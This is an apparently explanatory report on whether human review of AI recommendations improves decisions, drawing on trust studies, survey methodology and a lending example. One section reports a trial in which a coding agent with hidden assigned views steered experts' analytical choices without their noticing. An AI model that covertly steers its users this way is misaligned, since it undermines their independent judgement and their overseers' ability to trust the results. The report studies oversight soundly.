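| Pay a bonus for independent work on doubtful cases | More effort where it is most useful | Good for behaviour, weak for accuracy | "Independent" answers copy the AI |
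| Protect reasonable overrides from blame | More willingness to act on doubts | Weak: mock juries only | Reviewers note a problem but still follow the recommendation |
| Send each case to a person or to the AI | Higher accuracy with less work | Moderate: calculations from experiments | Serious errors among the cases nobody reviews |
| Vary the work and show reviewers its results | More motivation | Weak: eight tutors | Reviews get shorter although the cases are no easier |
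| Have reviewers decide some cases without AI | Less loss of skill | Weak: indirect and observational | Accuracy without AI falls |
| Limit what an agent may do without approval | Fewer, more careful approvals | Very weak: mostly argument | Overseers approve long plans within seconds |

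## Separating trust in an overseen system from the quality of its decisions

Applicants may trust a lender more because a loan officer checks the AI's recommendations, whether or not the officer catches any mistakes. The lender could then cite satisfied applicants as proof that review works, even if its officers made the decisions slightly worse, as in the running example. Evidence about trust is hard to use without knowing whose trust was measured and what they trusted.

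### Whose trust, and in what

The loan officer may trust the AI system, expecting its recommendations to be right. The applicant may trust the overseen decision, which the system and the officer produce together. The lender's managers may trust the review step as a control, expecting officers to stop bad recommendations before the loan is paid out. These kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. If officers lose faith in the model, managers may trust the review step more because they assume suspicious officers are careful. The workplace surveys discussed in the next section ask staff whether they trust AI, so they don't measure the applicant's trust.

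Researchers also use the word "trust" loosely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that they had studied it inconsistently. The review treats trust as an attitude that involves positive expectations and vulnerability. By that definition, people with nothing to lose aren't really trusting, yet many experiments ask people about imaginary decisions.

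In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An officer with a throughput target may follow recommendations they distrust.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capabilities justify, and distrust is less. They call how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability its resolution. In the earlier example, the lender's model is right on 98% of its 850 confident recommendations but only 78% of the other 150. An officer who expects it to be right 95% of the time on every file is correct on average but has poor resolution, and will probably check the less confident recommendations too little. Trust can also be slow to adjust. In the heart-sound experiment,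 physicians' trust did not fall until the AI was wrong about every recording.

The same standard applies to the other two kinds of trust. A manager's trust in the review step is calibrated if it follows the officers' catch rate and wrong-override rate. An applicant's trust should follow the accuracy of the reviewed decisions, but applicants never see that figure, so they have to go by signs such as whether an officer was involved.

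### Trusting an algorithm that one may adjust

People can become more willing to use an AI system just because they are able to change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report three studies in which people made forecasts for money and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. This was true even when they could make only very small changes, and allowing larger changes added little.

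The researchers did measure accuracy, and people who could modify the forecasts performed better because they used the algorithm more. The result doesn't show that a reviewer's changes improve an algorithm's output. If a lender's officers keep ignoring a good model, an override button might be an easy way to get them to use it. But it could also make them comfortable with a model that has started to fail.

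### How people react to a human in the loop

In 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo published an early test of public reactions, an online experiment about planning nursing care in Japan. Assuring people that humans were still involved in the decisions raised their trust in the AI. Participants judged only a description of the service, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would receive a better care plan.

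Later work mostly agrees, with exceptions that depend on the task. In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary and found that they trusted decisions more when humans were involved, except in financial investment. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and humans much alike at assigning or scheduling work, but considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

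In the largest recent experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary medical visits for a rash and asked them to choose one visit from each pair. An AI system made the first diagnosis in every visit. The researchers randomly varied the other details, such as whether a clinician was present, how good the AI was and who had approved it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each detail affects people's choices.

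| Detail of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 percentage points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than one | 19.1 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No such approval | 11.1 points |
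| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | 7.8 points |

A hospital with a poor AI system could therefore gain about as much acceptance by putting a clinician in the room as by buying a system as good as a general practitioner. The better system would, by definition, make better diagnoses, but it is unknown whether the clinician would also improve them, because nobody in the experiment received a diagnosis.

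Knowing about oversight can also change how people protect themselves. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, telling people that a health professional oversaw an AI device raised the odds that they would intend to use it by 47% (95% confidence interval 12% to 94%). If half of them would otherwise have intended to use it, that increase would bring the share to about 60%. The same information lowered the odds of their wanting a second opinion by 25%, but it did not significantly raise their trust in the device's results. If the professional's oversight is poor, patients who skip the second opinion lose a check that might have caught a mistake.

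Merely being able to reach a person seems to have less effect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions in which some participants learned that claimants could appeal to human administrators. This raised trust slightly but changed people's overall view of using AI little.

### A bank where researchers measured trust and accuracy

Unlike those experiments, the study in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) scored decisions. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice about investing in personal loans.

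Yang and colleagues first trained an AI model on about a million past loans. It predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating, and made a final recommendation. They earned money for being right. Their final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time, so they were using their own judgement. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.23). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from eight points worse to two points better. The researchers conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, though with so few bankers a moderate loss is still possible.

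Next, the researchers gave customers in the bank's branches €100 to invest in each of ten loans, with a chance of being paid the real outcome of one decision. Customers decided once alone and once after advice. The researchers presented the advice as coming from the AI, from a banker who had worked with AI, or from a banker alone. The AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. The table shows how often final decisions followed the advice.

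| | AI alone | Banker with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, four loans with identical advice | 68.3% | 79.2% | 10.9 points |
| Customers, all ten loans, adjusted | | | 15.5 points |
| Online participants, identical advice on all ten loans | 65% | 71% | About 6 points, or 7.1 after adjustment |

The adjusted figures allow for differences between people and between loans. The branch result is based on 45 customers who heard from the AI and 42 who heard from a banker with AI, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25 points. The descriptions of the advisers also differed in ways other than the banker's presence. The online experiment, with 87 people, removed most of these differences, and all participants were told that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The effect was smaller but still present.

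Online participants followed the banker even though they estimated the banker's accuracy as significantly lower than the AI's, which they put at close to 70%. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the adviser, among people who were unsure of their own decisions. In the branches, too, the effect was clear only for the riskier loans. Customers who believed a banker had worked without AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, which suggests that they were responding to the banker rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

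Customers who heard from a banker with AI ended up with payoffs about 45% higher, on a scale that gives extra weight to avoiding large losses. But the researchers had given these customers the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan, which smooths out individual bankers' mistakes. Yang and colleagues also warn that customers would be worse off if a banker's presence led them to follow poor advice.

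*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) reports two more recent experiments that found almost the opposite reaction. People read the same investment report with different labels and considered it least credible when the label said that a human had supervised the AI, although the labels' effects were small and made no difference to what people invested. In the second experiment, credibility depended mostly on whether people inferred that someone competent had reviewed the work before they saw it, which suggests why a label may fail. A branch customer may find that easier to believe of a banker than of an unnamed supervisor.

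People can be wrong to believe that a competent person reviewed the work, and the In-Mind article describes three ways in which such trust can be unwarranted. Patients may trust a diagnosis more after a doctor approves it, even though the approval didn't make it more accurate. They may also wrongly assume that the doctor can explain the AI's output, or that the doctor has the authority to change it. A lender that advertises its officers' reviews invites applicants to make the same three assumptions, and would have to check each one separately.

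### Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this kind of reassurance does harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts about human oversight of government algorithms. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot reliably do what the rules ask of them.
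2. The rules still reassure policymakers and the public that an algorithm is safe to use.
3. The rules therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, and let the institutions responsible for them avoid blame.

To support the first premise, Green examines three kinds of policy. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can comply by adding a nominal reviewer. Others let officials override the algorithm, but officials often override it when it is right. Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight usually expect the reviewer to understand the system, but explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones. Green also cites research finding that police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were.

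The second premise rests largely on official reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

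Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast from February 2026, the legal scholar Johann Laux describes this danger with Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone". A front-line worker can absorb the blame that would otherwise fall on the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

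The argument's phrase "cannot reliably" fairly summarises the average experiment, but it is too sweeping for every arrangement. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County limited the damage from faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and the law students checking court files caught most of the AI's errors. Green calls the possible improvement an open empirical question, but doubts that training or better design can remove the problem. The experiments on public trust mostly support the premise that oversight reassures people, though the investment report shows that it doesn't always do so.

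The conclusion also needs evidence about what agencies would have done without oversight rules. The Wisconsin ruling comes close to providing it, because the court allowed the tool to be used only if the judge kept discretion. But an agency that praises its reviewers might have bought the same system without such rules.

Green also argues that some uses of algorithms, such as police facial recognition, may be unjust however accurate they are. Even a perfect reviewer would correct the errors in such a system but leave the injustice in place, and might make the system harder to oppose.

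### Replies and alternatives

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but responds differently, by borrowing from democratic government, which limits officials' power because they may not be wise or honest. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. For example, a lender might have a second officer decide a sample of files without seeing the first officer's answer, and let applicants appeal to somebody outside the team.

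Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that good oversight depends on a reviewer's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. For example, a confident AI output may discourage an officer from asking a colleague for advice. Both proposals are plausible, but they are arguments about design, not tests of whether reviewers then catch more errors.

Green would require evidence before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and show that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The algorithm's role would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous, open tests support it, whether or not people trust it.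 A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, Green would involve algorithms only as far as research shows a benefit.

This proposal would also calibrate managers' trust. Laux gives the example of an organisation that hands its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to confirm that it has instructed the overseer. He says the organisation would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instructions work. He concedes that this is slow and costly. Delaying deployment also does harm if the people deciding now make more mistakes than the new system would. Evidence from before deployment can also go out of date when the developer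 updates the model or the reviewers get used to it.

Others reply that oversight is valuable for reasons besides accuracy, as Crootof and colleagues' list of nine reasons suggests. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI. It focuses instead on whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. An applicant who can explain a gap in their earnings to an officer is treated with more respect than one who only gets an automatic email, even if the officer then refuses the loan.

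Trust ratings can't substitute for measures of these other benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which describing the benefits of AI for routine tasks raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When the description stressed dependence on AI, 81.6% of people felt they lacked control, compared with 45.4% when it described purely human management.

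A lender that keeps its officers for the sake of dignity or accountability can look for direct evidence of both. It can count how many refused applicants received an explanation they could use, and how many appeals changed the decision. It can also check whether anyone with power over the model had to answer for the last serious mistake.

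## Reading surveys that link oversight with better decisions

Surveys that link human oversight with better decisions record what people say about oversight, which may differ from its actual effect. This is true of both business polls and academic questionnaires, including those with hundreds of respondents. A lender that has never measured its officers' catch rate may cite such a survey instead.

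### What business polls ask

CIO.com, a publication for IT managers, polled decision-makers for the UK arm of PwC, a professional services firm. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) reports that 93% of them call oversight of AI important or critical, but only 7% have embedded it consistently across their organisation. When asked what a human in the loop had improved most, 53% named accuracy, 19% customer outcomes and 11% operational resilience. PwC calls the 53% "a clear payoff".

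That figure ranks the outcomes but doesn't measure them. A respondent who thinks oversight greatly improved accuracy gives the same answer as one who thinks it improved accuracy slightly and nothing else. PwC doesn't give the wording of the question, so readers can't tell whether respondents could answer that nothing had improved. If the 53% and the 7% describe the same group, at least 46% of respondents credited oversight with better accuracy even though their own organisation applied it inconsistently. PwC also doesn't report the number of respondents or the response rate.

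Connext Global (2026) gives more detail about its method. In January 2026 it used Pollfish, an online survey platform, to question 1,000 American adults who use AI in their daily work. It gives no response rate and doesn't mention weighting, which adjusts a sample to resemble the population. Asked what reliable AI looks like, 17% of respondents chose AI that runs on its own, 35% chose AI with light review and 35% chose AI with dedicated oversight. Of all respondents, 64% expected the need for human checking to grow.

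Connext Global sells remote staffing, so it benefits if companies believe that AI needs more people around it. PwC has a similar interest. In PwC's CIO.com webinar, *Drive successful AI through good governance, oversight and accountability*, the firm's technology chief says that it implements human-in-the-loop processes with its clients. Such an interest can affect which questions a firm asks and which answers it puts in the headline, even if the answers are true. Connext Global's headline attributes the 17% to "U.S. adults", although the survey excluded everyone who doesn't use AI at work.

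None of the Connext Global questions compares reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. The respondents believe that AI needs checking, and they may well be right, but a lender can't learn from their answers whether its officers' checks would work.

Some polls also combine two questions in one. Salivio (2026), in *UK firms embed AI in workflows but keep human control*, reports an SAP survey in which 79% of more than 750 British IT decision-makers said that AI assistants had increased productivity without reducing human control. A respondent who saw higher productivity but less control could not accurately agree or disagree. Other questions are about possible benefits. In a US survey, PwC (2025) asked 310 business leaders to select the biggest benefits organisations "can gain" from responsible AI and AI governance. A leader could tick a benefit that their own company had never had.

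### Questionnaires that correlate two ratings

In academic questionnaire studies, researchers ask the same people about oversight and about results, then calculate whether the answers are correlated. For results, respondents usually rate perceived decision quality, which is their own opinion of how good the decisions are rather than a score against ground truth.

Suppose researchers invite 2,000 managers to take part and 400 reply, a response rate of 20%. The managers rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. Four are about oversight, such as "People here check AI recommendations carefully before acting on them." The other four are about results, such as "AI has helped us make better decisions." The researchers average each set of four into a scale and find that the two scales have a correlation of 0.50. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the scales do not rise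 or fall together.)

Researchers often analyse survey data with a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once. They draw the model as boxes joined by arrows, with one arrow running from oversight to decision quality, and they choose that arrow's direction based on their theory. If everybody answered the questions about oversight and decision quality on the same day, a model with the arrow reversed may fit the answers equally well.

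The paper might then conclude that oversight improves decision quality. Several other things could produce the same correlation, even in a large and carefully analysed sample.

### How the answers can mislead

The same manager rates both the oversight and the decisions. A manager who is proud of the AI project may rate both highly, and one who is tired of it may rate both poorly. Managers can also infer one answer from the other. A manager who believes that careful checking must lead to better decisions, and has just reported careful checking, may report good decisions to be consistent, in which case the correlation reflects a belief that oversight works.

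Respondents may also understand "oversight" differently. KPMG's *Making AI scale across the enterprise* uses "human-in-the-loop" for an approach in which a person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision by an AI agent. Many of those decisions would not meet the definition used here, which requires a person to act on each case. Polls also differ in what they measure. Mitchell (2026), in *UK tech leaders back AI, but skills & governance lag*, reports a poll in which the consultancy Wavestone counted companies that had introduced measures such as human oversight. Greenberg, in *Human-in-the-loop Still in 69% of AI Decisions as Adoption Soars*, reports a poll in which the software company Dynatrace counted decisions instead of organisations, and the results of the two polls differ accordingly.

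| Poll | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Decision-makers, number not given | Oversight consistently embedded across the organisation | 7% |
| KPMG | UK organisations | A person validates outputs but not each agent action or decision | 39% |
| Dynatrace | 842 senior technology leaders worldwide | AI-powered decisions that include a human check | 69% |
| Wavestone | 200 senior IT leaders at large UK organisations | Organisations citing human oversight | 78% |

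A journalist could cite the first row as evidence that oversight is rare and the last as evidence that it is normal. The Dynatrace figure has another problem, because technology leaders can only guess what share of decisions someone checked unless their company logs every one.

Survey respondents also lack ground truth about which decisions were correct. The officers in the running example made decisions slightly worse, but their manager might sincerely report that they had improved them. When an officer finds a payslip that doesn't match the application, colleagues hear about it, but nobody hears about a wrong refusal. Even a manager who pays close attention can therefore overestimate the reviewers.

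The manager may also be comparing current decisions with those the office made before it had AI, as many people naturally would if asked whether AI with human oversight has led to better decisions. The pooled experiments suggest that they would often be right to answer yes, but that improvement would be augmentation, not evidence that the reviewer adds anything to the AI.

Opinions can't show that oversight fails to improve decisions, either. *Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026) concludes from survey findings that organisations should not treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard. The experiments support that advice much better than a survey could.

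Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Few managers would tell a pollster that human oversight of AI is unimportant, so the 93% in the PwC poll is hardly surprising. Respondents in that poll were also often rating their own department's work, since the technology function was accountable for AI-supported decisions in 63% of organisations. Among IT leaders, 92% expressed high confidence in their ability to override AI outputs, while only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limits. These two figures may not be comparable, because "high" confidence probably includes people who would not have said "completely", so the gap does not necessarily show that IT leaders trust their controls more than their staff.

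People who reply to a survey can differ from those who don't. Suppose that half of the 2,000 managers in the imaginary study are satisfied with their oversight. If 30% of the satisfied managers reply but only 10% of the others do, the researchers receive 300 replies from satisfied managers and 100 from the others. They would report that 75% of managers are satisfied, when the true figure is 50%. With the same reply rates, inviting 20,000 managers would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be about 75%.

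Finally, a survey at one point in time can't show what came first. A well-run lender may have careful officers, clean data and a well-tested model, and make good decisions mainly because of the data and the model. Its managers would truthfully report both good oversight and good decisions. A survey can also hide the benefits of oversight. If lenders add reviewers after a run of expensive mistakes, those with the most oversight may make the worst decisions for a while, even if the reviewers are improving them.

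### Common method variance

Common method variance is correlation between two survey measures that comes from how researchers measured them, not from what they measure. Response habits can cause it, because some people tend to agree with any statement, while others rarely choose the ends of a scale.

Suppose that careful oversight and perceived decision quality are completely unrelated, but that 20% of the variance in each scale comes from the same habit. Variance is a measure of how much the managers' scores differ. With both scales adjusted to have a variance of 1, each manager's scores are

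oversight = √0.2 × *habit* + √0.8 × *u*

quality = √0.2 × *habit* + √0.8 × *v*

Here *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each score, and they are unrelated to each other and to the habit. The two scores share only the habit, so their correlation is √0.2 × √0.2, or 0.20.

For a correlation of 0.20 among 400 respondents, the usual test statistic is 0.20 × √398 / √(1 − 0.04), or about 4.07. The researchers would report *p* < 0.001 and correctly conclude that the correlation is not due to sampling chance. It would appear again in the next survey, because the next group of managers would have the same habits when filling in forms. A small *p*-value therefore doesn't help to distinguish a real effect of oversight from these shared habits.

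The habit also inflates a real relationship. If the correlation between *u* and *v* is *ρ*, the researchers will observe a correlation of 0.20 + 0.80*ρ*. The 0.50 in the imaginary study would then correspond to a *ρ* of 0.375.

Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003) give the standard account of the problem in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*. They cite an estimate that about a quarter of the variance in a typical measure comes from systematic errors of this general kind, so the 20% in the example is not extreme. They divide the remedies into changes to the study and statistical corrections.

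The best change is to get the two measures from different sources. At the loan desk, the officers could describe how they review files, while an auditor who hasn't seen their answers scores a sample of their decisions. Researchers can also separate the measures in time, for example by asking about oversight in March and decisions in June. That reduces the influence of a good or bad day, but a manager who admires the company in March will probably still admire it in June. Researchers can also promise anonymity, vary the order of the questions and replace vague statements with specific questions. People are less likely to respond out of habit to "How many files did you review yesterday?" than to "We review files carefully."

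One statistical correction uses a marker, a question that should be unrelated to either scale, such as how much managers like their office furniture. If the answers correlate at 0.20 with both scales, the researchers can treat 0.20 as the effect of habit and remove it with the formula (*r* − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), where *r* is the observed correlation. In the example, this turns 0.50 back into 0.375. The method works only if the habit affects all the questions equally. Managers who want to appear responsible about AI have no similar reason to overstate how much they like their furniture, so the correction would not remove the effect of that motive.

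Many papers rely instead on Harman's single-factor test. The researchers put all the survey items into a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the answers. If no single factor explains most of the variance, commonly defined as more than 50%, they conclude that common method variance is not a serious problem.

A study can pass this test even when its main result is entirely spurious. Suppose that items within each four-item scale correlate at 0.60, and that items from different scales correlate at 0.14 because of a shared habit. The two scales then correlate at 0.20, as before. The largest factor accounts for 42% of the variance, which is under the limit, so the paper would report that it had checked for the problem and not found it. Podsakoff and colleagues criticise the test as insensitive and point out that it does not remove the effect of the method.

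### Spector's objection

Spector (2006), however, argues in *Method Variance in Organizational Research* that the popular version of this concern is close to an urban legend. If using one questionnaire automatically inflated every correlation, all its scales should be correlated with one another, but many are not. Correlations between measures from the same source are also not always higher than those between measures from different sources. Spector recommends asking what could bias each measure instead of assuming that a method biases them all equally.

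Random error is another reason not to dismiss every survey correlation. People misread statements or tick the wrong box, which makes correlations smaller. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each scale is habit, 20% is random error and 60% reflects what the scale is supposed to measure. The observed correlation is then 0.20 + 0.60*ρ*, where *ρ* is the true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.50, the observed correlation will also be 0.50, because the two distortions cancel out. If the true correlation is 0.80, the observed correlation will be only 0.68.

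But they don't cancel when oversight has no relationship with decision quality, and the survey will still show 0.20. The error does most harm in this case, because someone judging a lender's claim needs to know whether there is any effect at all.

Examining each measure, as Spector advises, also gives specific grounds for suspicion here. Statements about careful oversight and good decisions both ask managers to judge their own organisation, and the more flattering answer to both is obvious. This would be much less of a concern in a study that compared, say, reported weekly working hours with company size. A survey of oversight would be more convincing if it included other flattering statements about the organisation and found that decision quality was related to oversight but not to those.

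### What people report and what they do

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial that compared people's accounts of their work with what they had done. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the analysis of whether one thing causes another.

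Each participant spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, estimating the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended extending the programme or ending it. On the way they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options:

- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs;
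- whether to adjust for differences between farms or compare how much each group had changed over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether to give every farm equal weight or weight farms by how much they produced.

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

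Participants chose the option that the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and 14% when it argued for the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of these decisions would have been different if the coin toss had made the agent argue for the other option.

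KIberblick reports that when participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched sides 60% of the time. But in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant had expressed one, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The participants' own accounts give a different impression. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that participants could recall most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that the agent's views had been assigned. Participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

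These people were not necessarily being dishonest or careless. Someone who hears a good argument and accepts it can reasonably call the conclusion their own, and people who have to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying who thought of them. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, if a survey had asked these analysts whether they had exercised independent judgement, many would probably have sincerely said yes, although coin flips had settled most of their choices. Turner (2026) similarly concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

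The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.069). With only 50 people, the true direct effect could be zero or well above 17 points. The agent may also have affected the recommendation indirectly, through participants' earlier choices. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations correctly from the options the agent had favoured in the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation in a new trial.

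The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but according to KIberblick only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before collecting any data prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most interesting result. Here they could in principle have looked at a third of the sample first. This is a small concern for the 86%, which is so far from 50% that a different analysis could hardly explain it. It would matter more for a borderline result, and the recommendation result missed the usual threshold even under the registered plan.

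The trial doesn't measure whether people catch mistakes, because both options were defensible in every decision. Its participants also worked with an agent to produce an analysis, while a loan officer reviews a finished recommendation. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An experienced loan officer with firm views about self-employed borrowers might be harder to influence.

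An ordinary agent, with no hidden instructions to take sides, may still favour some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If several lenders asked the same model how to treat irregular income, they might all adopt its usual answer, and each might describe that answer as its own policy.

Other evidence suggests that people don't reliably report what influences them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as heavily as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement. In the heart-sound experiment, most physicians didn't report that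 the AI had become less reliable, even after ten wrong recommendations in a row.

These findings cast doubt on some reassuring survey results. SurveyMonkey (2026), in a poll of American workers conducted with the broadcaster CNBC, reports that people who use AI feel more productive and more confident and "show no signs of overreliance". But workers who relied too much on AI without realising it would feel the same way, so the poll is good evidence that AI users feel confident but very weak evidence that their reliance is appropriate.

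### What surveys can establish

Surveys are much better at measuring how common a practice is than at showing whether it improves decisions. The quality of the estimate depends largely on how the pollster finds respondents. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026) uses a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses. Everyone at a sampled address has a known chance of being invited, whether or not they spend time on survey websites. The researchers questioned 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 and weighted the results to represent the employed population. For an answer that 20% of people give, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after accounting for the weighting.

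The size of the relevant group matters too. IT Brief New Zealand reports that only 23% of chief information officers at large British businesses can monitor all of their company's AI agents in real time. The figure appears to come from the Harris Poll survey covered in Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. That survey had 600 respondents worldwide but only 75 in the UK. If so, the 23% represents about 17 people, and even with a random sample the true figure could be from about 13% to 33%. That is still enough to show that real-time monitoring of every agent is far from universal at these companies.

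A count of formal arrangements is also more reliable than a judgement of how well they work. BSI, the British standards organisation, reports in *Human by Design* (2026) that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme. A manager can check whether such a programme exists, but its quality is harder to judge. According to workers surveyed by SurveyMonkey, most companies have no official AI policy. Some of these workers may not have heard of their company's policy, but a lender would want to know that too.

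Surveys can also identify obstacles at work. In the PwC poll, many organisations reviewed their human-in-the-loop controls no more than once a quarter. An organisation that updates its model every month might therefore use several versions before it checks the controls again. Respondents can report that schedule correctly without knowing whether reviewers improve accuracy.

Workers also have direct knowledge of their workload. Connext Global found that only 4% of workers rarely have to do follow-up work on AI output. When the output needs fixing, 46% said that this takes about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said that it takes longer. HR Dive reports that the business software company Workday found that rework and poor output cancelled out almost 40% of apparent productivity gains from AI. These numbers are rough, because workers can misjudge time and both companies sell products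 related to the problem, but they still give a lender good reason to check whether nine minutes per file is enough.

For a lender, the most useful survey may be one of its own officers, who know some things that no log records. If an officer doubts a recommendation but accepts it anyway, the system records only an agreement. In an anonymous questionnaire, the lender can ask how often this happened in the past month and whether the reason was lack of time, fear of blame or uncertainty about the rules. The survey can't replace a direct test of the officers' decisions, but if half the officers report accepting recommendations they doubted because they were short of time, the lender can fix that problem before running the test.

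## Testing a review step in your own organisation

To find out whether its loan officers improve the AI's decisions, a lender has to compare the officers' decisions with answers it knows to be right. Most of the test uses ordinary files, but some recommendations are deliberately wrong. These are called seeded errors, and they save the lender from waiting for enough real errors to occur.

### The decision and its right answer

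The lender first writes down which decision it is testing, what counts as a correct decision, and how much worse a missed error is than a wrong override. Repayment is a poor standard for a test that should take weeks, because the data arrive late and cover only approved loans. A panel is quicker. Two senior underwriters could decide each file separately after confirming the applicant's income with the employer, and a third could settle disagreements. None of them should see the AI output or the officer's decision. When repayment data arrive, the lender can check whether the approved loans that the panel would have refused defaulted more often than those it would have approved.

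To find the net effect of review, the panel needs to judge only the overrides, because review changed nothing where the officer accepted the recommendation. At the loan desk, overrides make up about 54 of each week's 1,000 files. The catch rate takes more work because it also depends on the errors that officers let through. The panel would have to look for these in a random sample of accepted recommendations, and 200 such files would contain only about five errors.

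### What to log

For each file, the software should log the AI output, the final decision and any judgement the officer makes before seeing the output. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also advises organisations to log what reviewers considered when making their decisions.

The first judgement helps to explain why an officer accepted an AI error. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends approving a loan and the officer approves it. If the officer's first judgement was also to approve, they probably missed the problem and may need better evidence or more training. If it was to refuse, they had the right answer but abandoned it, perhaps out of deference to the system or fear of blame.

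The software should also record the AI output on files where the officer doesn't see it, a practice Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The lender then knows what the AI alone would have decided on every file, without having to let it make the decisions.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

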